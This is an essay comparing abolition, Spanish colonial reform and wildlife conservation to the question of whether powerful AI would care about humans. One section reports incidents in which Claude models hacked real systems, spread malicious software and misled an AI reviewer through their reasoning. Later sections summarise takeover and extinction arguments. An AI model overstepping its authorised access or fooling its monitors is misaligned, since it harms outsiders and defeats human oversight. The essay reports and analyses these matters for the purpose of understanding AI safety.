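Enslaved people made slavery expensive and dangerous to maintain. In 1791 they rose in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, and after thirteen years of war they founded Haiti. Britain tried to conquer the colony in the 1790s and lost more than 12,000 soldiers, mostly to yellow fever. The revolt did not help British abolitionists at first, because it frightened conservatives who already associated reform with the French Revolution. In the longer run it removed Britain's main competitor in sugar and showed that a similar revolt could happen in Jamaica.

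In December 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans stopped work, burned plantations and killed about 14 white people. The planters' militias and courts killed hundreds in return, and white mobs burned the chapels of missionaries they blamed for the revolt. These reprisals disgusted many British churchgoers, who sent money and preachers to Jamaica. In 1832 the abolitionist Thomas Buxton told the Commons that keeping slavery would lead to civil war in the colonies. Parliament passed the emancipation law the following year, after receiving petitions with almost 1.5 million signatures, nearly twice the number of people who could vote.

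Most abolitionists opposed paying the owners, because they thought nobody could rightfully own a person. But many members of Parliament feared setting a precedent against private property, so Parliament compensated only the owners. Assadi hopes the same fear will protect humans from AI systems, but here it protected slaveholders. The freed people had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" for up to six more years. Another round of petitions ended the scheme early, in 1838.

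Freed people received no land either, and property requirements kept nearly all of them from voting. In 1865 Black Jamaicans protested at Morant Bay over land and unfair courts, and the protest turned violent. Soldiers killed more than 400 people, and the island's assembly then handed its powers to the British government. Moral concern had ended slavery but had given freed people very little property or influence.

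### Spain's New Laws

Bartolomé de las Casas was a Spanish colonist in the Caribbean before he became the best-known defender of its people. He held an *encomienda*, a royal grant that let a colonist collect tribute and labour from a group of Indians. In 1514 he gave it up and began to campaign against the system, later as a Dominican friar. His concern had limits at first, and he suggested importing African slaves to spare the Indians, a proposal he later bitterly regretted.

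In 1542 King Charles I issued the New Laws, which banned the enslavement of Indians, stopped new encomiendas and returned existing ones to the crown when their holders died. Charles had a selfish reason to agree with Las Casas, since he did not want the conquerors to become hereditary lords an ocean away. But Las Casas and his allies were sincere, and on paper they had won more than Britain's abolitionists had after twenty years of campaigning.

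The colonists would lose their families' income, and in Peru they had most of the weapons. The colonists there rebelled under Gonzalo Pizarro, a brother of the man who had conquered the Incas, and killed the viceroy who had come to enforce the laws. *New Laws of 1542* describes how the viceroy in New Spain, now Mexico, avoided a revolt by not enforcing the provisions that the colonists hated most. In 1545 the king let holders pass their encomiendas on for another generation. His envoy defeated Pizarro in 1548, partly by offering the other rebels pardons and telling them that the king had given way.

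The laws still achieved something. The ban on enslavement remained, though Spain later allowed exceptions in frontier wars. Judges in Mexico freed a few thousand people in the 1550s, and many encomiendas eventually returned to the crown. But the Indians kept paying tribute and owing labour in other forms.

British planters were much less able to resist than the colonists in Peru. Many lived in England, and those in the Caribbean relied on British troops to put down revolts and on British consumers to buy their sugar. Parliament could also afford to compensate them by spreading the cost among millions of taxpayers. Charles was often short of money and depended on American silver, so he could neither compensate the colonists easily nor risk losing Peru.

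Las Casas's opponents also showed how people can obey a moral rule without letting it restrain them. From 1513, before Spanish commanders could lawfully attack Indians, they had to read out a statement demanding submission to the king. Some read it in Spanish to people who didn't understand it, or to empty villages, and Las Casas wrote that he did not know whether to laugh or cry.

### Wider concern is not a law of history

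Moral concern has not widened steadily from family and tribe to foreigners and animals, though Britain's change of heart can look like one step in such a process. France abolished slavery in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. By 1944 Germany was forcing more than seven million foreigners to work for it, and the Soviet Union had filled its labour camps. According to The New York Review of Books, Drescher's later history of slavery treats these systems as a reversion. We therefore can't rely on a law of widening concern to predict that a superintelligence would care about humans more than humans care about each other.

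Moral concern has often widened where it came to require less sacrifice. Many rich countries now have laws to protect wildlife and isolated peoples, and rules against cruelty to animals are stricter than they were in the 1960s. Yet people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, roughly ten times as many as in the 1960s. Judging the past by present values also makes it easy to find progress there. If the losing side in past moral disputes had won, its descendants would probably call that victory progress.

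Kaufmann and Pape suspect that people almost never care enough about outsiders to make large sacrifices for their sake alone, and that such sacrifices are more likely when helping outsiders is part of reforming one's own society. They point out that the United States left Somalia after eighteen of its soldiers died. Their theory comes from one case, as they acknowledge, so it may exaggerate the importance of features peculiar to Britain in the 1800s. But the shortage of other cases is evidence that sacrifices on this scale are rare.

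### Training AI to care about people

Unlike the Indians or the enslaved Jamaicans, people today can try to shape the values of the party that may become stronger than them. A language model first learns to predict human writing. Developers then train it further by rewarding some kinds of answers and discouraging others.

Some developers base this later training on written principles. In one version, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, then learns from the improved answers. A model can also pick which of two answers fits the principles better, and developers use these choices as a training signal. This lets them teach values in many more situations than people could review by hand.

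In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the principles for Anthropic's model Claude. They want Claude to have "genuine care" for the people it works with and for humanity. They mostly prefer good judgement to strict rules, partly because narrow training can have broad effects. For example, a model that learns to recommend professional help even when that doesn't help the person may come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about people. They also think values imposed from outside tend to be brittle, so they explain their reasons and hope Claude will come to agree.

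The document says this may not work, because training is imperfect and a version of Claude could have harmful values without anyone intending it. For now, it therefore tells Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its own ethical judgement.

In practice, "humans" here means a few companies. Most people have little influence over Claude's values, just as Jamaicans had little over the sermons in English chapels. An article in Lawfare argues that Anthropic overstates the legitimacy of Claude's constitution and plays down where the power to shape AI behaviour lies.

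### How Claude behaved in 2026

The best recent evidence about such training comes from accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of data. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

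In the worst incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library that programmers use worldwide. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that none of this was real, despite strong evidence that it was. Anthropic then reran the model from points in the middle of the incident and changed what it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more willing to admit that it might do harm, but its behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable, and then it stopped.

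One of the other models stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, but it carried on in most reruns. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed it had permission because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it did not have permission.

Anthropic blames the incidents on recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it finish the task. This looks a lot like the Spanish commanders reading to empty villages. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks or tried to hide what they had done, so the incidents don't show that Claude was hostile to people. But its concern for strangers could give way to something as minor as an exercise.

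Newer models did better but still behaved badly in testing. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the rules and counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent of runs, while its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent. The exercise was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use. Anthropic also found that extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning, though it could not identify the original cause. Its tests before release had not revealed a problem this serious.

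Two Anthropic reports followed in October. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by a British government institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases that did very little harm, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website.

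### Whether trained concern would last

There is a reasonable case that concern learned from people will last. Human writing contains detailed ideas of kindness, fairness and promises, so training can strengthen something the model already understands. For this reason, Askell and colleagues expect Claude to reason with human concepts. Developers can also put a model through the same moral test hundreds of times and correct it, which nobody could do with a king. If a model came to see caring about people as part of who it is, its motive would resemble the Dissenters', who accepted high costs because they thought their own souls and country were at stake.

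The opposing view is that the concern is shallow. One commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Claude a "bizarre alien mind" whose preferences people have only a very limited ability to inspect or steer. On this view, a model can sound kind because it was trained on what kind people say, and may have quite different preferences once it is much more capable. The incidents don't prove this, but Mythos 5 was clearly better at describing good behaviour than at practising it.

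Britain's record is mildly encouraging about how much the strong might give up. If powerful AI systems were willing to forgo 1.8 percent of a vastly larger economy, humans could live very well on it. But today's models have given up very little for people's sake, and Mythos 5 would not even give up on an exercise. Training rewards models for being polite and helpful, so that behavior doesn't show what they would do if protecting humans meant giving up land or energy they wanted.

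Moral concern could also drift unnoticed as AI systems do more of the training of their successors, particularly if the systems checking for drift reasoned in the same way. The Mythos 5 incident hinted at this. Another AI system that reviewed the record for Anthropic flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning persuaded it that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the reviewer flagged about half.

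AI systems that cared about humans might, like the abolitionists, get their way even as a minority if the others needed their support. But they might also want to run our lives. The abolitionists had little respect for African cultures and hoped to turn the people they freed into pious, hard-working Christians. In 1861 Britain annexed Lagos, partly in the name of ending the slave trade there. *Claude's Constitution* tries to guard against this by telling Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, even when it disagrees with them.

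## Reserves and protected species

Enslaved Jamaicans could revolt, and missionaries could tell British churchgoers what happened afterwards. Animals can't organise a revolt or explain what they want. Roughly two hundred small human groups avoid contact with outsiders, so they also have no voice in the states around them. These animals and peoples keep little beyond what the stronger party chooses to leave them.

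### How other mammals have fared

*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domestic mammals combined. People and domestic mammals now weigh more than five times as much as they did then. The total weight of wild mammals has fallen by about 70 percent, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025).

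| Millions of tonnes (rounded) | 1850s | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Wild land mammals | 50 | 20 |
| Wild marine mammals | 130 | 40 |
| People and domestic mammals | 200 | 1,100 |

The world's dogs now weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals, and its farmed pigs about as much as all its whales, seals and other marine mammals, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). People took habitat for farmland and killed animals for meat, oil and ivory, but nobody set out to reduce wild mammals as a whole. Only about 2 percent of marine mammal species died out, so a count of extinctions would have missed most of the loss.

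Estimates of the total weight of wild land mammals are uncertain. Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, estimated it at 20 million tonnes, with a range of 13 to 38 million. Critics used local population densities instead and got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answered that ten species made up about 85 percent of this weight, and that the method implied far more animals than most experts think exist. Even 55 million tonnes would be less than a tenth of the weight of the world's livestock.

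### Animals that people need

Farm animals multiplied because they were useful. At any one time people keep roughly 27 billion chickens, 1.6 billion cattle and a billion pigs. People kill many more than that each year, because most chickens live only a few weeks. They also kill roughly 100 billion farmed fish a year.

A farmer has what Olson called an encompassing interest in his animals, since he gains from their future output. But he cares about the output of the whole farm, and he can often raise it by making each animal worse off. Suppose a cage holds four hens that each lay 300 eggs a year, or 1,200 in total. Adding two more hens crowds the cage and lowers each hen's output to 260, but the total rises to 1,560. The farmer will add them if the extra 360 eggs are worth more than the two hens and their feed.

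Breeding has had similar effects. Modern meat chickens grow about four times as fast as those of the 1950s and reach slaughter weight in about six weeks, when many have trouble walking. Hatcheries kill around 7 billion male chicks a year, mostly on the day they hatch, because males can't lay eggs and egg-laying breeds grow too slowly to be worth fattening. Like the planters who could buy new captives from slave ships, farmers need their animals but have little reason to look after any particular one.

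A large population is poor evidence that a weaker party is doing well. Some farm animals, such as beef cattle on good pasture, may have decent lives. But chickens are far more numerous, and the animals whose numbers grew most live in some of the worst conditions.

### Whales were saved late

Industrial whalers killed almost 3 million whales in the twentieth century. In 1946 the whaling countries set up a commission to manage the hunt, but for decades it allowed them to catch far more than the whales could replace. The number of Antarctic blue whales fell from more than 200,000 to a few hundred.

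The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. By then most whaling countries had stopped, because whales had become too scarce for hunting to cover the cost of the ships and manufacturers had switched to vegetable oil for margarine and soap. The ban therefore required little of most governments that voted for it. Norway objected and still hunts minke whales, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling in its own waters.

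The ban still did a lot of good. Marine mammal biomass began to recover after it took effect, according to the magazine Nautilus, though the Weizmann Institute of Science calls the recovery of the great whales very partial. Humpbacks off Brazil have grown from about 450 to about 25,000, close to their original number. Late protection came too late for the whales already killed, but it can work for a species that still has enough members to breed.

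### How well protection works

Conservation usually helps. *The positive impact of conservation action* (Langhammer and colleagues, 2024) combined 186 studies, covering 665 trials, that compared conservation with what would have happened without it. In two thirds of cases, conservation improved the state of nature or slowed its decline. Controlling invasive species, restoring habitat and creating protected areas all worked well.

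Conservation projects can slow a decline without stopping it, and researchers probably study well-run projects more often than neglected ones. Some projects lose their funding and end unannounced. The University of Kent's *The hidden abandonment crisis affecting global conservation* warns that governments still count these as successes.

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 is one of the strongest laws of this kind. It forbids people to "take" a listed animal, which includes killing, trapping or harming it, and requires federal agencies not to endanger the survival of its species. Nearly all of the listed American species still exist, although only a few dozen have recovered enough to come off the list. Animals can't enforce the act themselves, but it lets private citizens sue to enforce it, and environmental groups often do.

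In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it threatened the snail darter, a fish about as long as a finger. The justices said Congress had meant to prevent extinctions "whatever the cost". Congress exempted the dam the following year. The fish survived, partly because biologists had moved some to other rivers.

The Endangered Species Act became weaker in 2026. Since 1975, the government's definition of "harm" had included destroying habitat in ways that killed or injured wildlife. The government removed this definition, effective 14 September (Jones, 2026, *ESA Harm Rule Reshapes Wildlife Protection*). Changing a habitat now counts as a forbidden taking only if the facts show direct injury or death. Federal agencies must still avoid destroying habitat officially designated as critical. Environmental groups fear that the change will open habitats to development,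 according to ABC News' *Environmentalists decry Trump admin's changing of 'harm' in Endangered Species Act* (2026). It is too early to measure the effect, but the government didn't need a new act of Congress to make the change.

### Why so many reserves are on poor land

Protected and conserved areas now cover 18.45 percent of the world's land and 10.03 percent of its sea, according to Protected Planet's *Discover the world’s protected and conserved areas*. Many of them allow fishing, logging or grazing. Mongabay (2026) reports that only about 3.3 percent of the sea is fully or highly protected, and that this could fall by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points if the United States succeeds in reopening four large Pacific reserves to commercial fishing. Britain counts 28 percent of its land as protected, but a coalition of wildlife groups found that less than 6 percent is managed effectively for nature.

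Governments have also tended to protect land that few people wanted. *High and Far* (Joppa and Pfaff, 2009) divided 147 countries into squares one kilometre wide and checked what predicted whether a square was protected. Slope made a clear difference in 132 countries, and protected land was steeper in 107 of them. Distance from roads mattered in 134, and protected land was more remote in 108 of them. The strictest reserves were steeper and more remote than the others.

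Reserves on remote mountainsides look more effective than they are, since nobody was likely to clear that land anyway. *Forest Loss in Protected Areas and Intact Forest Landscapes* describes a study in which Joppa and Pfaff compared protected land with similar unprotected land. This comparison lowered the estimated benefit of protection in 80 percent of the countries studied, but protection still reduced the conversion of natural land in 75 percent of the countries.

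Reserves can prevent much more deforestation when they are on land that people want. In the Brazilian Amazon, reserves closer to roads prevented about five times as much deforestation as remote ones in an earlier period and three times as much in a later one, according to *Protected Areas’ Impacts on Brazilian Amazon Deforestation*. So Brazil was able to protect valuable land when it enforced its rules.

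Protection often weakens when someone finds a more profitable use for the land. The database PADDDtracker records more than 4,400 legal changes between 1892 and 2020 that loosened the rules of a protected area, shrank it or abolished it. About 61 percent were linked to industrial-scale extraction or development, such as mines, oil wells and large farms. In 2010, for example, the Brazilian state of Rondônia abolished ten reserves and weakened four others when it authorised a hydroelectric dam.

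These changes are few compared with the nearly 300,000 protected areas on land today, and governments sometimes reverse them. President Trump cut the Bears Ears monument in Utah by 85 percent in 2017, and President Biden restored it in 2021. But many reserves have lasted in places where nobody had much reason to remove them, so their survival is weak evidence of whether they would last if the land became valuable.

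### Peoples who are left alone

The closest human parallel to a nature reserve is the territory of an isolated people. North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, covers about 60 square kilometres and has perhaps 50 to 200 inhabitants. India claims the island but doesn't govern the islanders. It forbids anyone to come within five nautical miles, and its ships patrol the area.

The islanders have good reason to avoid outsiders. In 1880 a British officer took an elderly couple and four children to Port Blair, the colonial capital. The couple soon died, and he sent the children home with presents. The neighbouring Great Andamanese had far more contact with the colony and shrank from several thousand people in 1858 to about fifty today, largely because of disease.

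From the late 1960s, Indian officials and anthropologists took coconuts and other gifts to North Sentinel Island. The islanders sometimes accepted them and sometimes shot arrows, and India ended the visits in the 1990s. In 2018 the islanders killed an American missionary who had landed illegally. India prosecuted none of them and left his body on the island.

The Sentinelese have some leverage over trespassers because of their arrows, but almost none over the Indian state, which could easily take the island. India leaves them alone because many officials think it is right, because contact would probably kill them, and because the island has little economic value. Great Nicobar, in the same territory, lies near one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. India plans to build a port, an airport and a new town there, although the island's forest is home to a few hundred Shompen, most of whom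 also avoid outsiders.

Brazil used to seek out isolated peoples and attract them with knives and cooking pots. Contact often killed at least half of a group within a few years. The Panará fell from several hundred people to fewer than 80 within about two years of contact in 1973. Sydney Possuelo, who had led contact expeditions himself, urged the government's Indigenous agency, FUNAI, to adopt a policy of no contact, and it did so in 1987. Its staff look for huts and footprints, close the surrounding land to outsiders and make contact only in an emergency. FUNAI has records of 114 possible isolated groups and has confirmed 28 of them.

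The campaign group Survival International counted 196 isolated groups worldwide in October 2025, most of them in Brazil. It estimates that loggers threaten about 65 percent of the groups and miners about 40 percent, and that half could disappear within ten years if governments don't act. That forecast comes from campaigners and must be rough, since nobody can directly count people who live in isolation. But these threats have destroyed groups before. In Rondônia, settlers and gunmen killed all but one member of a people whose name nobody knows. FUNAI closed some 8,000 hectares to outsiders for the survivor, who lived there alone for about 26 years and died in 2022.

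Where protection works, isolated peoples keep their lives, the use of their land and almost complete self-government. In Brazil, Indigenous peoples have a permanent right to live on their land and use what it provides, though the federal government owns it. But an isolated group can't influence whether anyone enforces that right, and most such groups probably don't know the protection policy exists. Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president from 2019 to 2022, had promised not to grant Indigenous peoples another centimetre of land, and in 2020 his government put a former missionary in charge of isolated peoples. Other Indigenous Brazilians, who could vote and sue, went to the Supreme Court that year and won an order to protect isolated groups from Covid.

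Some anthropologists doubt that leaving isolated peoples alone is best for them. Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in 2015 that such small groups are unlikely to survive for long, and that well-planned contact with doctors present would save lives. Survival International and many Indigenous organisations reply that the decision belongs to the people themselves, and that governments have rarely provided the doctors. Asking isolated peoples what they want would itself require contact.

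### What it would cost to spare Earth

A superintelligence might want far more energy than Earth receives. It could surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere, and would then have to leave a gap if Earth was to get any sunlight. From the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius r of about 6,400 kilometres at a distance d of 150 million kilometres. The disc's share of all the sunlight is

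πr² / 4πd² = (6,400 / 300,000,000)²,

or about 4.5 ten-billionths. Some optimists conclude that AI systems would leave Earth alone because they would hardly notice the loss.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI wouldn't spare Earth just because doing so would take few of its resources. He compares the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to about $77 of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. His fortune would cover only about two billion such gifts, and there are far more possible gifts than that. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that cared about people could easily save them, but he thinks nobody knows how to build one and that the size of the solar system doesn't help solve that problem.

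Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*. An indifferent AI could use the Sun's energy and burn Earth's plants and animals for fuel. It would also have a reason to kill people, because they might build a rival superintelligence. A commenter replies that the AI could assign several AI police officers to every human and still use only a tiny share of its resources.

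Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led the development of an early method of training models on human feedback, thinks an AI that cared even slightly about humans might spare them. In a comment on Soares's post, he estimates that an AI would lose between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by sparing people. Most of that loss would come from delay, since an AI that had to keep Earth habitable might expand into space about a month later. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates that about one part in five billion of the reachable universe moves out of reach each year as the universe expands. At that rate, an AI delayed by a month would lose about one part in 60 billion.

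Christiano points out that people spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's resources, about $100 a year, on preserving the environment, helping strangers and respecting gods they don't believe in. He expects AI systems to have messy preferences too, and thinks we can't be confident that none of them would favour the civilisation that built them.

Overall, he thinks there is roughly an even chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. He worries more about conflict than about the demand for sunlight. An AI at war with a rival might lose if it slowed down by even a few days. An impatient AI would also lose a lot by waiting. If it valued income a year from now at half of income today, postponing everything for a month would reduce the value of its plans by about 6 percent.

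Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* reaches a similar conclusion. Its admittedly rough guesses are that, if misaligned AI takes over, there is about a 25 percent chance of human extinction and about half of all people die on average. It adds that an AI that cared very slightly about people might keep them in shelters while it boiled the oceans. By Yudkowsky's own figures, keeping people alive could take only a small share of the available energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food would take much more energy, but still far less than Earth receives.

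### Would slight concern be enough?

The conservation record gives Christiano some support. Governments, companies and charities spend very roughly $130 billion a year on conserving nature, which is about a thousandth of the world economy and more than a billion times his $100. Wild mammals declined anyway, but sparing them would have required much more than that. People would have had to give up a good part of their farmland, which covers almost half of the world's habitable land. If an AI cared about people as much as we care about wildlife, and if sparing Earth took only a billionth of its resources, people would probably be safe.

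But people have also wiped out species they could have spared at almost no cost. The great auk was a large flightless seabird that hunters killed for its meat and feathers. In 1844 fishermen killed the last known breeding pair, on a rock off Iceland, because collectors paid well for the rare bird. Sparing the pair would have cost the fishermen only a small sum, but nobody who cared about the species was there to compensate them. Yudkowsky is right that a weaker party isn't safe just because a stronger one would lose little by sparing it.

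Another problem is that governments have created relatively few reserves on flat land next to roads, and Earth would at first be more like that land than like a remote mountain. It would be a negligible part of an AI civilisation that spanned many galaxies, but early on it would have all the mines, factories and power stations. A very patient AI might accept a month's delay for the sake of people, but one that feared a rival might see Earth as the most valuable place it had. If people survived that early period, protecting them would require the AI to give up much less.

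Soares has a different objection. He thinks an AI is fairly likely to care a little about something like humans, but that it might prefer an improved version to the people who exist. He suspects humans would do the same to nature, for example by redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffered. People have already done something similar to dogs. Owners love their bulldogs, but breeders have given them such flat faces and large heads that many struggle to breathe, and vets deliver most of their puppies by caesarean.

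Concern for a species can also harm individuals. In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over thirty years because they were driving out the rarer spotted owl. An AI that valued humanity only as a species could keep a few thousand people and have no reason to protect the rest.

The policy of no contact is evidence that stronger powers can learn to care about a weaker party in a way that suits that party better. Brazil and India first tried to win isolated peoples over with gifts, and stopped after contact killed many of them and others made it clear that they wanted to be left alone. Humans could explain their wishes to an AI far more clearly than the Sentinelese can by shooting arrows at visitors, but that may not be enough. In 1991 Uganda evicted the Batwa from their forests to protect mountain gorillas, even though the Batwa could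 speak to its officials. There are now more than a thousand mountain gorillas, and most of the evicted Batwa received no land.
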